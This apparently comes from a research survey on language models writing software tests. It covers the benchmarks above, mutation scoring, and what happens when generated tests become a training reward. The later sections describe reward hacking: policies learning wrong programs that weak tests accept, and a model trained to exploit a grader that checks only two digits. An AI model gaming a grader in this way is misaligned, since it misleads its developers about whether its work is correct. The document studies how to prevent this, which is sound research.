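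The 18% figure could be too high or too low for grader building. Someone writing a training task usually has a reference solution, so they can run the tests on it and repair any that fail. SWT-Bench hides the fix, so its models can't do this. But SWT-Bench checks the tests against only one correct program, the developers' fix, and tests that accept it may still reject other valid fixes. Hiding the fix helps here because a model working only from the issue is less likely to demand a particular function name, as the pylint test did.

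### Writing a test and fixing the bug

One might expect a model that can fix a bug to be able to write a test for it, since both tasks require understanding what is wrong. Mündler and colleagues checked this with GPT-4 in SWE-agent. It wrote successful tests for 44 of the 276 issues and fixed 50. If the two results were unrelated, the expected number of issues in both groups would be

44 × 50 / 276 ≈ 8.

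The system both fixed and wrote a successful test for 7 issues. It wrote a successful test for 14% of the issues it could fix, compared with 16% of all issues. A simpler method without an agent gave a similar result. It wrote successful tests for 26 issues and fixed 16, with one issue in both groups.

These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate connection. Chance alone would usually produce an overlap of between 4 and 12, so an overlap of 7 is still consistent with one. The experiment also used a single model, which solved fewer than a fifth of the issues whether it was fixing bugs or writing tests for them. Still, the experiment shows that this model's success at fixing a particular bug was a poor guide to whether it could test for that bug.

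Mündler and colleagues write that systems that are better at writing tests are generally also better at fixing bugs, even though the issues a system can write tests for aren't necessarily the ones it can fix. A high test-writing score may therefore still reflect general programming ability.

SWT-Bench also used generated tests to judge generated code, which is close to what a grader does. SWE-agent wrote a fix and a set of tests for each issue, and a filter kept the fix only if it passed all the tests. Of the fixes it kept, 47.8% were correct, more than twice the share without the filter. But it also discarded four out of five correct fixes (20% recall).

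As a rough estimate, 10 of SWE-agent's 50 correct fixes would have passed the filter, along with 11 wrong ones. If the other 226 issues all had wrong fixes, the false acceptance rate was about 5% and the false rejection rate about 80%. The reward gap J between correct and wrong attempts would then be 1 − 0.05 − 0.80 = 0.15, compared with 1 for a perfect grader.

Tests that reject most correct fixes can still help a developer who only wants a short list of promising ones, but as a training reward they would give most correct fixes no reward. These error rates shouldn't be applied to current models, which write far better tests. The labels are also imperfect, because Mündler and colleagues judged the fixes with SWE-bench's own tests, which contain errors. But the experiment shows how the tests perform on fixes other than the developers' own, which the benchmark's success rate can't show.

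### Full marks for a test that accepts a wrong fix

SWT-Bench runs each submission on one faulty program and one correct program. A test that fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one gets full marks, even if it would also pass on many other wrong programs.

Suppose the faulty parse_date contains a line that sets the last day of February to 28. The developers replace it with two lines. The first works out whether the year is a leap year, and the second sets the last day to 29 or 28 accordingly. A model submits a single test, which expects parse_date to accept "2024-02-29". The results are:

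| Version of parse_date | Correct? | Result of the test | Does SWT-Bench run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February always has 28 days | No | Fails | Yes |
| The developers' leap-year rule | Yes | Passes | Yes |
| February always has 29 days | No | Passes | No |

The submission meets the success rule, and its change coverage is 100% because any date in February runs all three changed lines. But if it were used as a grader, it would give a reward of 1 to a repair that accepts 29 February 2023. Reinforcement learning could easily produce that repair, since changing 28 to 29 is simpler than writing the leap-year rule.

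The five-test grader from the background section gets the same score. Its additional tests can't improve the result, and the whole submission fails if any of them fails on the developers' fix. The success rule therefore favours submitting one safe test. A grader for training needs many tests, including ones for awkward cases, because each of these rules out a wrong answer that the policy might otherwise learn. Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't measure the detection of edge cases.

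Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues (2024), in *TDD-Bench Verified*, tried to give credit for thoroughness. Their benchmark has 449 issues, which they filtered from SWE-bench Verified by removing those whose tests didn't behave as expected or whose software they couldn't set up. For each issue, the score is

(1 if the tests fail before the fix and all pass after it, otherwise 0) × coverage of the changed lines.

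The evaluation runs only the submitted tests, so a disturbance to an existing test, as in Catch2, doesn't count against the model.

In practice, coverage made little difference to the overall score, because tests that caught the bug usually ran more than 90% of the changed lines. The best system, which used GPT-4o, had a fail-to-pass rate of 23.6% and an overall score of 22.6.

One of their examples is a real bug in Django, a framework for building websites. Django treated fields in two different data models as equal if both models had inherited the field from the same parent. GPT-4o wrote a fail-to-pass test that checks that the fields are no longer equal. The developers' test also checks how the fields sort relative to one another. A repair that changed equality but left the sorting as it was would pass GPT-4o's test and fail the developers'. Under SWT-Bench's success rule, the two tests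 would score the same. TDD-Bench Verified distinguishes them by coverage, which is 0.71 for GPT-4o's test and 0.96 for the developers'. Coverage helps here because the missing check involves code that GPT-4o's test never runs. It couldn't detect the gap in the parse_date test, which runs every changed line.

Detecting that gap requires running the tests on more wrong programs. One way is to introduce many small artificial bugs and measure the share that the tests catch, known as the mutation score.

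## Whole test suites: coverage, mutation score and exposing wrong programs

Suppose parse_date leaves the leap-year question to a helper function:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The `%` sign gives the remainder of a division, so `year % 4 == 0` is true when the year is divisible by 4. Every fourth year is a leap year, except for century years that aren't divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 wasn't.

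Coverage is the share of executable lines that a test suite runs. If a test calls the function on 2024 and ignores the answer, coverage is 100% because the test runs the function's only line. But the test can fail only if the function crashes.

To measure the mutation score, a tool makes many copies of the program and introduces one small bug into each. These copies are mutants. A suite detects a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant:

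mutation score = mutants detected / mutants made.

Suppose the tool makes six mutants of is_leap_year. Three each reverse one of the comparisons (== becomes != or the reverse), one changes "and" to "or", one changes "or" to "and", and the last changes 400 to 401. The final column below shows how each suite handles an easy mistake to make, forgetting the 400-year rule and writing `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0`.

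| Test suite | Coverage | Mutants detected | Program without the 400-year rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the function on 2024, checks nothing | 100% | 0 of 6 | Passes |
| Checks the answers for 2024, 2023 and 1900 | 100% | 5 of 6 | Passes |
| Checks 2000 as well | 100% | 6 of 6 | Fails |

The second suite misses the mutant with 401 because none of its three years is divisible by 400. The wrong program passes for the same reason, so in this case the surviving mutant shows which test is missing. But even the third suite passes a program that replaces the 400-year rule with `year == 2000`, which gives the wrong answer for 1600, a leap year. Mutants are all small changes to one program, while a policy can write a program that is wrong in a quite different way.

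Some mutants also behave exactly like the original. Changing `year % 4 == 0` to `year % 4 <= 0` has no effect, since the remainder is never negative here. No test can detect such a mutant, so even a very good suite may score below 100%.

### TestGenEval

*TESTGENEVAL* (Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2024) applies both measures to real software. It has 1,210 pairs of files from 11 Python projects in SWE-bench, each made up of a source file and the test file that the developers wrote for it.

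In the suite-writing task, the model sees the source file and some examples of how to import it, and writes a complete test file in one attempt. In the completion task, it also sees some or all of the existing test file and adds one test. Depending on the version, the new test is the first in the file, the last, or an extra one added to the developers' complete file.

GPT-4o had the best results of the ten models, with 35.2% coverage and a mutation score of 18.8%. These scores are dated, but their breakdown is still useful. For 36% of the files, GPT-4o wrote no test that passed on the existing code. On the remaining files, its coverage was 54.9% and its mutation score 29.4%. Many tests therefore failed before their ability to detect bugs could matter. For example, one file contains a Django class that manages database records. GPT-4o tested it without a database and its tests passed, while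 Llama 3.1 405B and Codestral 22B tried to use real database models and failed.

Writing tests that pass and writing tests that detect bugs were partly separate abilities. Codestral wrote at least one passing test for 72.7% of the files, a higher share than GPT-4o, but its tests detected only 14.2% of the mutants.

The completion task is weak evidence of skill at detecting bugs. Codestral wrote a passing final test within five tries in 74.3% of cases, but no model's final test raised coverage by more than half a percentage point. Nearly all of these tests ran code that the existing tests already ran. Jain and colleagues didn't measure the mutation score for this task because of the cost.

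Mutation scores are slow to compute because every mutant requires another run of the whole suite. With a limit of one hour per file, 20% of the files ran out of time, although this added only about one percentage point of uncertainty to the scores. Jain and colleagues rank models by coverage because it is faster to compute and, in their results, closely correlated with the mutation score. They also warn that coverage is easy to game. A test can raise it without checking anything, so the correlation may not hold once a model is trained to raise coverage.

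Across ten models, scores on TestGenEval had a weak positive correlation with scores on two other benchmarks, HumanEval and TestEval. In HumanEval, models write short functions from descriptions. In TestEval, they write tests for 210 solutions to LeetCode programming puzzles, and are scored on whether the tests run as much of the code as possible, reach a chosen line or branch, or follow a chosen path. With only ten models, a few odd results can weaken a correlation, and Gemma 9B did badly on TestEval because it didn't follow the required format. The best models' tests also run nearly 100% of the lines in TestEval's short programs, which leaves little room to tell those models apart.

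### Scores of newer models

*TestForge* (2025) describes a later system, which its developers ran on all 1,210 files. The system runs the model's tests, shows the model the errors and the lines its tests missed, and asks it to improve them. This beat a single attempt by 15.0% on mutation score. Scores for 2026 models come from other benchmarks, whose tasks and tools differ too much for their results to be compared.

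*TestSuiteBench* (2026) is the closest of these to grader building, because agents write the suites from a specification. Claude Opus 5 reached a mutation score of 55.5%, averaging 37 minutes and $10.56 per task. All the other agents in the main comparison scored below 40%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 31.3% at its lowest reasoning setting to 46.5% at its highest, while its cost per task rose from $0.45 to $2.40.

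Most of these agents were competent programmers. All but two weaker models wrote programs that scored between 86% and 93% on the benchmark's reference tests, and nearly all their tests were valid. Their test suites still missed roughly half or more of the artificial bugs.

Scores can be far lower in other settings. *XREPOTEST* (2026) covers tests for functions inside larger projects. GPT-5.2 had the best mutation scores of the 14 models, but they were only 19.6% for Go, 6.3% for Ruby and 4.1% for Rust.

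A low score may again mean that the tests don't run. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), GPT-5.2 wrote working suites for 78 classes, up from 46, when it did some reasoning before answering. For Claude Sonnet, the number rose from 58 to 64, but the mutation score was almost unchanged on the classes where both versions worked, so reasoning mainly helped that model write tests that run.

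### Strengthening and maintaining a suite

A grader's author can usually revise the first version. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MutGen that repeatedly shows the model which mutants its tests failed to detect and prompts it to write tests that would detect them.

One of their examples is a Java function that checks dates. For April, it rejects any day below 1 or above 30. A mutant rejects day 1 as well. Models tended to test day 0, which both versions reject, and days in the middle of the month, which both accept. The two versions give different results only for 1 April. For another function, a model's tests had 100% coverage and a mutation score of 4%.

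MutGen reached mutation scores of about 89% on 204 short functions, higher than simple prompting or an older test-writing program that doesn't use a language model. The task exercises validation because the model has to work out what its tests overlooked from the bugs they failed to catch. This is easier than writing a grader, though, because the system supplies the bugs and reports which ones the tests missed.

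*TAM-Eval* (Bruches, Alperovich and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can both create and maintain test suites. Its 1,539 tasks come from Python, Java and Go projects and are of three kinds. In creation tasks, the model writes missing tests. In repair tasks, it fixes a suite that the researchers have damaged, for instance by removing checks or adding calls that crash. In update tasks, it receives the current code with an older version of its test file and has to bring the tests up to date.

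GPT-5 did best, with a pass rate of 42.4% after up to three attempts. On average, it raised coverage by 20.8 percentage points and the mutation score by 11.7. Updating tests was the hardest task for all the models, with smaller gains in mutation score than creating or repairing tests. Results also varied greatly by language. GPT-5 raised the mutation score by 28.1 points in Go but only 0.5 in Python.

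Newer agents do much better on a related task. In *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), as in SWT-Bench, successful tests must fail on the old code and pass on the new. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, succeeded in 74.4% of cases when updating tests and 77.5% when writing new ones. But the new tests that passed detected only 56.6% of mutants, which shows that a test can detect the change that prompted it and still miss many other bugs.

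Of the tasks in these benchmarks, maintaining tests is the most similar to diagnosing and repairing a grader. But these tasks treat the current code as correct, so any failing test must be out of date. Someone repairing a grader first has to find out whether the test or the program is wrong.

### Tests that record what the code does

The same assumption affects mutation testing in general. Suppose a project's `is_leap_year` contains only `year % 4 == 0`. A test that wrongly asserts that 1900 was a leap year passes on this code and helps detect its mutants, while a test that correctly asserts the opposite fails and earns nothing. A test suite therefore gets a high score by asserting what the program does, whether or not that behavior is correct.

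Jain and colleagues acknowledge that generated tests can assert that faulty code is correct. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), a study of 11 models, omits mutation testing from its experiment on faulty code for this reason. Mutation testing requires tests that pass on the code, which excludes the tests that expose the bug.

MutGen's date function illustrates the problem. It allows 29 February in every year, as does the wrong repair of parse_date. A test that expected the function to reject 29 February 2023 would fail. MutGen would then try to repair the test, and discard it if that failed, because the final suite contains only passing tests.

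The assumption is reasonable when a suite is used, as usual, to warn developers that a later change has broken something, and it is sometimes reasonable for graders too. Training tasks often come with a reference solution, and if that solution is right, recording its behaviour is a good start. If it is wrong, the tests will repeat its mistake, as in the K2 Team's concordant bugs. The tests may also require incidental details, such as an exact error message. Neither fault lowers the mutation score, and the extra requirements can raise it. A high score therefore shows that a suite is sensitive to changes in one program, which a grader needs to be, but not that the suite follows the specification.

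### Finding inputs that break wrong programs

Other benchmarks use wrong programs that people wrote. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, introduced TestCase-Eval. It has 500 problems from the programming contest website Codeforces, with 200 incorrect submissions for each.

In the first task, fault coverage, the model sees only the problem and writes N test inputs. Its score is the share of the wrong submissions that at least one input exposes:

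Cov@N = |F(t₁) ∪ … ∪ F(t_N)| / |F_total|.

F(tᵢ) is the set of wrong submissions that input tᵢ exposes, and F_total is the set of all wrong submissions. If one input exposes 100 of 200 wrong submissions, and a second exposes 90, 60 of which the first also exposes, Cov@2 is 130/200, or 65%. An input doesn't raise the score if the other inputs already expose every submission it exposes.

In the second task, fault exposure, the model also sees one wrong program and has a single chance to write an input that breaks it:

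fault exposure rate = (1/|F|) × Σ e(fᵢ, tᵢ).

Here F is a selected set of wrong programs, and e(fᵢ, tᵢ) is 1 if the input tᵢ exposes the fault in program fᵢ and 0 if it doesn't. The rate is the share of programs whose faults the model exposes. Codeforces contestants do the same to rivals' solutions, which is known as hacking.

For comparison, two strong contestants did both tasks on 20 randomly chosen problems. The results, in per cent, were:

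| | One input (Cov@1) | 20 inputs (Cov@20) | Fault exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2 | 97.2 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8 | 95.7 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3 | 80.0 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o | 36.4 | 73.5 | 31.7 |

With 20 inputs, Qwen3-32B, the best of the 19 models, almost matched the experts. The experts exposed far more faults when they could read the wrong program, but the models gained little or nothing from reading it. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the two tasks don't use exactly the same wrong programs, but the difference is large. These models could think of inputs that are awkward for programs in general, but were poor at working out what was wrong with a particular program.

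The models had particular trouble exposing programs that were correct but too slow. Qwen3-32B exposed 52.2% of the programs that gave wrong answers and 21.2% of those that exceeded the time limit. All the models date from 2025 or earlier and the human figures come from only two people, so the measured gap between models and humans is outdated and imprecise.

TestCase-Eval avoids recording faulty behaviour as correct, because the wrong programs come with known verdicts and a correct solution supplies the right answers. But this means the model doesn't have to work out those answers itself. Yang, Kuang and colleagues also excluded problems with several valid outputs, so the model never has to write a check that accepts them all.

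### Attacking solutions that had already passed

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, picked out programs that an existing grader had wrongly accepted. These were submissions that passed the tests in CodeContest⁺, a collection of contest problems, but had failed the contest's official tests. A language-model agent, also called CodeHacker, then tried to write an input to break each one.

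Before attacking, the agent calibrates two programs: a validator, which decides whether an input obeys the rules of the problem, and a checker, which decides whether an output is correct. It gives the validator illegal inputs it might accept and unusual legal ones it might reject. It gives the checker wrong outputs that look right and correct outputs in an unexpected form. Whenever either program judges one of these wrongly, the agent rewrites that program and tries again. To guard against its own mistakes about what is correct, the agent uses small inputs, reasons step by step and has a second model review the result. People had to step in for fewer than 5% of the cases.

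The existing validators rejected some valid inputs and accepted some invalid ones. In one problem, memory blocks could have size 2⁰, but the validator rejected an exponent of 0, so no test could include the smallest block. Another problem limited the number of friendships in a social network to 100,000, but its validator allowed about two million. A correct solution written for the stated limit could run out of time on an input above it and be falsely rejected.

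The agent then examines the target program, runs it on small inputs to confirm a suspected weakness, and writes code that generates the attack. Some attacks use very large inputs. Others are more specialised, such as those against the few submissions that compare texts by their hashes, which are short numbers computed from the text. For these, the agent constructs two different texts with the same hash. An attack counts only if the input is legal, the standard solution handles it correctly and the target fails.

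The researchers measured the effect on 2,000 problems by the true negative rate, the share of wrong submissions that the tests reject. It rose from 85.7% to 96.3% for problems with one correct output and from 84.0% to 96.1% for problems that need a special checker. The share of correct submissions that passed hardly changed. For problems with one correct output, it went from 96.0% to 95.9%, so the gap in average reward between correct and wrong submissions widened from about 0.82 to 0.92.

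The attacks account for most of this increase. On the problems with a special checker, the better validator lowered the true negative rate from 82.2% to 82.1%, because some wrong submissions had been failing only on illegal inputs. The better checker then raised it to 84.0%, and the new tests raised it to 96.1%.

CodeHacker wrote its tests against wrong submissions from the same collection the researchers used to measure the improvement, so the tests may catch fewer new wrong programs. Shi, Yin and colleagues also interpret every drop in the pass rate of accepted submissions as evidence that the tests found a hidden bug. Some drops could be, but the pass rate alone can't rule out that the tests rejected correct programs.

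CodeHacker's comparison of models shows that general ability clearly matters for breaking programs, but that models with similar coding ability can differ widely in how many programs they break. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash solved 78.4% and 78.6% of problems on the original tests. As the model behind CodeHacker, GPT-5-Mini broke 51.4% of the target programs and Gemini broke 35.7%. DeepSeek V3.2 was best at both, solving 83.3% of problems and breaking 64.8% of programs, though it broke only 23.8% without reasoning.

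The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, once with the original tests and once with the strengthened ones. A program earned 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. They then evaluated the models on problems from AtCoder, a different contest site. The share that each model solved on the first try, in per cent, was:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
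| Before training | 91.0 | 63.2 | 11.8 |
| Trained with the original tests | 94.0 | 58.8 | 15.1 |
| Trained with the strengthened tests | 94.0 | 66.2 | 17.1 |

This is direct but thin evidence on whether better tests produce a better policy, which most test-writing benchmarks don't measure. The evaluation has 287 problems, and the percentages correspond to 122, 126 and 134 solved. The policy trained with the strengthened tests solved eight more problems than the one trained with the original tests, which could be due to chance.

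### Sound and discriminating tests

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, trained models to write tests with two properties. A test is sound if the reference solution passes it, and discriminating if wrong programs fail it. Suppose the wrong program is the one that treats every fourth year as a leap year:

| Test | Sound? | Discriminating? |
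|---|---|---|
| 2024 is a leap year | Yes | No |
| 1900 is not a leap year | Yes | Yes |
| 1900 is a leap year | No | No |

The last test is the most harmful, because it fails the correct program and passes the wrong one.

Each test consists of an input and the expected output, so unlike in TestCase-Eval, the model has to work out the correct output. In the first stage of training, the model receives a problem and a program and writes a test. It gets a reward of 1 if the test is sound, meaning that the reference solution produces the expected output, and isn't copied from an example in the problem. This reward alone would encourage trivial tests, so in the second stage the model receives a wrong program and gets a reward of 1 only if the test is sound and the wrong program fails it. The wrong programs come from the model's own recent attempts at solving problems, so they change as it improves.

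The order matters because a weak model almost never meets the stricter condition by chance. When Xu and colleagues used the second reward from the start, their smaller model received almost no reward for long periods. In the staged training, they switched to the second stage once about 75% of the tests were sound.

They also worked out when such tests can pick a correct program from several candidates. Let α be the probability that a test is unsound, and δ the probability that it is sound and breaks a given wrong program, taking the wrong program that is hardest to break. Suppose there are N candidates, at least one of them correct, and the one that passes the most of K independent tests wins. If δ is greater than α, then

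P(a wrong program wins) ≤ (N − 1) × exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2).

With 16 candidates, 100 tests, δ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the limit is about 0.5%. If α rises to 0.3, the limit exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Unsound tests therefore cancel out the benefit of discriminating ones. The main experiments used 16 or 32 tests per problem, too few for the formula to guarantee anything even with δ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, so the argument depends on the measured results. In further runs, using four times as many tests raised accuracy by one to two percentage points.

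For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues compared training on solving problems, on writing tests and on both. They measured how often a single program was correct, and how often the program was correct when the model chose among several with its own tests. TACO and LiveCodeBench are two collections of programming problems. The results, in per cent, were:

| Training | TACO: single program | TACO: chosen by tests | LiveCodeBench: single program | LiveCodeBench: chosen by tests |
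|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 5.8 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Solving only | 11.2 | 11.9 | 18.5 | 21.1 |
| Test writing only | 7.9 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| Both | 12.3 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 27.5 |

On TACO, training only on solving problems doubled the model's accuracy, but its tests were still almost useless for choosing among programs. Training on test writing made them much more useful. The LiveCodeBench results are less clear, because the untrained model's tests already added 7.6 points, slightly more than they added after training on test writing. The gain also depends on which programs are available to choose from, so it doesn't measure test quality alone. Still, the TACO results suggest that a small model can get much better at solving problems without getting much better at writing tests.

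Tests written by people remained hard to beat. On LiveCodeBench, an untrained model with 7 billion parameters chose a correct answer 43.0% of the time using its own tests and 46.0% using only the public tests, which average fewer than three per problem.

The method needs a reference solution during training because it has no other way to check whether a test is sound. To compute the reward for solving problems, Xu and colleagues scored the model's programs only with the tests that came with the collection, so the model could not exploit the tests it had written.

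## What happens when generated tests become the training reward

Suppose a policy makes 100 attempts at programming tasks and 10 of them are correct. A grader that accepts 95% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones will accept, on average, 9.5 correct attempts and 9 wrong ones, so only 51% of its rewards go to correct work. Halving the false acceptance rate to 5% raises this share to 68%.

The share of accepted attempts that are correct is the grader's precision. If c is the share of all attempts that are correct, then

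precision = c(1 − ρ⁻) / [c(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − c)ρ⁺],

where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are again the false acceptance and false rejection rates. The share of correct attempts that the grader accepts, 1 − ρ⁻, is its recall. In the example, removing every false rejection would raise precision only from 51% to 53%, because wrong attempts outnumber correct ones by nine to one. If half of the attempts were correct, the same grader would have a precision of 90%. Precision therefore depends on the policy as well as the tests, and tends to be lowest on the tasks that the policy finds hardest.

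Real tests can do worse than the grader in the example. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) states that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a collection of programming problems, are wrong.

A test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time, so training can reinforce that program. Random grading errors would only narrow the gap in reward between correct and wrong attempts.

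### Why accepted errors multiply

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when these accepted errors come to dominate. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks. They assume the grader never changes and never rejects a correct attempt. Let p be the share of attempts the grader accepts, and q the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. The share of attempts that are correct is then p(1 − q).

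Suppose 10 of 100 attempts are correct and the grader also accepts 9 wrong ones, so p is 0.19 and q is 0.47. If training doubles p and leaves q alone, the number of correct attempts doubles to 20. If q rises to 0.8 in the meantime, the number falls to between 7 and 8, even though the average reward has doubled. In general, reward rises while correctness falls whenever

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p).

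Moya and colleagues also give a condition for q to grow. Call the correct attempts G, the accepted errors H and the rejected attempts N. For each group, let v be the direction in which a small change to the policy's weights most increases the (logarithm of the) group's probability. The share of accepted errors grows if

(v_H − v_G) · (v_G − v_N) + q‖v_H − v_G‖² > 0.

The term with q is never negative. Accepted errors influence each update in proportion to their share of the accepted attempts, so a larger share pushes the policy harder towards producing them. The other term can be positive or negative. It is positive if the change that makes the policy prefer correct attempts to rejected ones also makes it prefer accepted errors to correct attempts. This could happen with parse_date, because the every-fourth-year rule begins with the same code as the true leap-year rule but is shorter. If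 the other term is negative and large enough, the share of accepted errors shrinks.

In small simulated decision problems, the outcome depended on what share of the accepted attempts were wrong at the start of training. At 50%, correctness fell throughout training. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 10%, both reward and correctness improved. The two graders in the opening example start at 49% and 32%, but the thresholds from such a simple simulation won't carry over to real training.

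The researchers then trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the grader accepts, and 40% answers that it rejects. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but 2.2% were correct.

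This is close to a worst case, because the hint makes cheating easier than doing the task and the model had practised copying the hint. But the experiment shows how completely an accepted error can displace the correct answer. Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect the problem from the training record alone, since the record would be identical if every accepted answer were correct. Detecting it requires outside knowledge of which answers are right. When the researchers supplied this knowledge for a random quarter of the accepted answers, and adjusted training to make the known errors less likely, correctness reached 95.2%.

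### Adding each type of error

The theory leaves out false rejections. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, examined both types of error when training reasoning models on contest problems. Their main models have 7 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers took unusual care over the tests, choosing ones with awkward and extreme inputs. They also removed problems with several valid answers, because comparing outputs directly would reject correct programs. Training on the remaining 8,520 problems raised the smaller model's score on LiveCodeBench from 44.4% to 51.8%.

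To see what happens when tests reject correct solutions, the researchers added training problems whose tests they couldn't verify or whose official solution failed the tests. Accuracy on the evaluation problems stopped improving early. They suggest that the policy abandoned correct methods after the faulty tests rejected them, and then lacked those methods for similar problems.

To see the effect of false acceptances, Chen and colleagues added problems with weak tests, including some from the training set of another model, DeepCoder. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped suddenly partway through training. They suspect the policy had learned to write programs that ignored rare cases or were simple but too slow, and that the stronger evaluation tests rejected these programs.

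The later drop fits the theory, in which correctness can rise before errors that the tests accept predominate. But the published results are training curves without error rates for the added tests, so they can't show how many bad tests it takes to harm training. The added problems may also have differed from the originals in other ways.

### Better tests for the same problems

He and colleagues measured the quality of their tests before training on them. Their method, HardTestGen, uses GPT-4o to produce inputs for contest problems in several ways:

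- GPT-4o writes ten small inputs directly.
- It writes a program that generates random inputs within the problem's limits. If the answers fall into categories, such as yes and no, it writes a separate generator for each category.
- It describes wrong or slow solutions that someone might submit, then writes generators for inputs that would break them.

The last method matters because random inputs often fail to expose slow programs. In one problem, a program must add up the distances from every point in a tree, or branching network, to its root. A program that traces each path separately is fast on random trees, which tend to be shallow, but takes too long on a tree that forms a single chain.

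GPT-4o also writes a program to reject invalid inputs and, for a quarter of the problems, another to decide whether two different outputs are equivalent. The expected outputs come from solutions written by people. The model calls cost about $0.23 per problem, far less than the task prices that Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted, though here the problems and solutions already existed.

The researchers compared these tests with those in TACO, using programs whose true verdicts they knew. The results, in per cent, are averages over four levels of difficulty:

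| Programs written by | TACO: precision | TACO: recall | HardTestGen: precision | HardTestGen: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 91.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 | 96.5 |
| People | 81.5 | 80.8 | 79.1 | 93.0 |

The new tests have much higher recall in every row, but their precision is slightly lower than TACO's on programs written by people. He and colleagues point out that 30.0% of the models' wrong programs fail because they run too slowly, compared with 14.9% of the human ones, and that the new tests' large inputs are especially good at catching slow programs. Precision falls as problems get harder. On the hardest problems, 17.8% of the Qwen programs that passed TACO's tests were correct, compared with 55.9% of those that passed the new tests.

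They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with each set of tests, and evaluated it on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench:

| | Solved on one try (%) | Solved at least once in ten tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5 | 56.2 |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0 | 57.1 |
| Trained with HardTestGen's tests | 39.4 | 64.8 |

The better tests produced the better policy, but the policy improved less than the tests did. On programs from a comparable model, the tests' precision was 18 points higher and their recall 13 points higher. The share of problems solved on one try differed by only 2.5 points, or fewer than three problems. The difference was larger over ten tries, at eight problems. Precision and recall improved together, so it's unclear from this experiment which one helped.

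A second experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers used their tests to select one program for the model to imitate on each of 4,989 problems. The model solved 38.5% of problems on one try before this training, 36.0% after imitating programs that passed, 34.0% after imitating programs that failed, and 32.8% after imitating programs chosen at random. All three selections lowered its score, and the random one lowered it most, even though it included some correct programs.

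Other projects use measures that don't depend on the share of correct programs. *CodeContests+* (2025), the source of the programs that CodeHacker attacked, reports the true positive rate (recall) and the true negative rate, which the CodeHacker study also reported. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) reports better results on both measures than the tests in the older CodeContests collection, in C/C++ and two versions of Python. J, the reward gap from the background section, is the sum of the two rates minus 1. These results still depend on which wrong programs the researchers chose. A test suite may reject nearly all the wrong programs people write and still accept the slow programs that a particular policy tends to write.

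### Tests aimed at faulty programs

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) directly compares several of these test sets. The paper's own method, RobustTests, first has a language model write many faulty programs for each problem. It keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all, since these are nearly correct. The model then writes tests that break at least one program in a given batch. A checking program removes invalid inputs, and a reference solution supplies the expected outputs. Finally, the method groups tests that break similar sets of programs and chooses some from each group, so the final suite covers many kinds of mistake.

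The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems with roughly 40 tests each. Some runs used an all-or-nothing reward. Others gave 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and one tenth of the share passed for anything in between. The scores on LiveCodeBench, in per cent, were:

| Tests used as the reward | All-or-nothing | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly by a model, then checked | 65.8 | – |
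| HardTestGen's method | 65.3 | – |
| CodeContests+ | 65.4 | 66.3 |
| CodeContests-O | 66.2 | – |
| RobustTests without the check for invalid inputs | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| RobustTests | 67.8 | 68.4 |

Zhang and colleagues report an advantage of about three points for their tests, but in that comparison only their tests gave partial credit. When both use the same all-or-nothing reward, their advantage over CodeContests+ is 2.4 points.

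HardTestGen's more elaborate method did no better here than writing tests directly. This doesn't necessarily contradict He and colleagues, who compared HardTestGen with TACO and used a much smaller policy. The limit of 40 tests per problem may also have removed many of the unusual inputs that make HardTestGen effective. Still, HardTestGen clearly improved precision and recall in one study but brought no benefit in training in another.

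Zhang and colleagues argue that the diversity of the tests is a better guide. They measure it with

TSP = (1/M) × Σ −(n_s/N) log₂(n_s/N),

where M is the number of faulty programs, N is the number of tests and n_s is the frequency of test s. The sum measures how evenly the tests spread over different kinds. It makes most sense if tests that break the same programs count as the same kind, although the definition doesn't spell this out. Four tests that all break the same programs would then contribute 0, while four that each break different ones would contribute 2.

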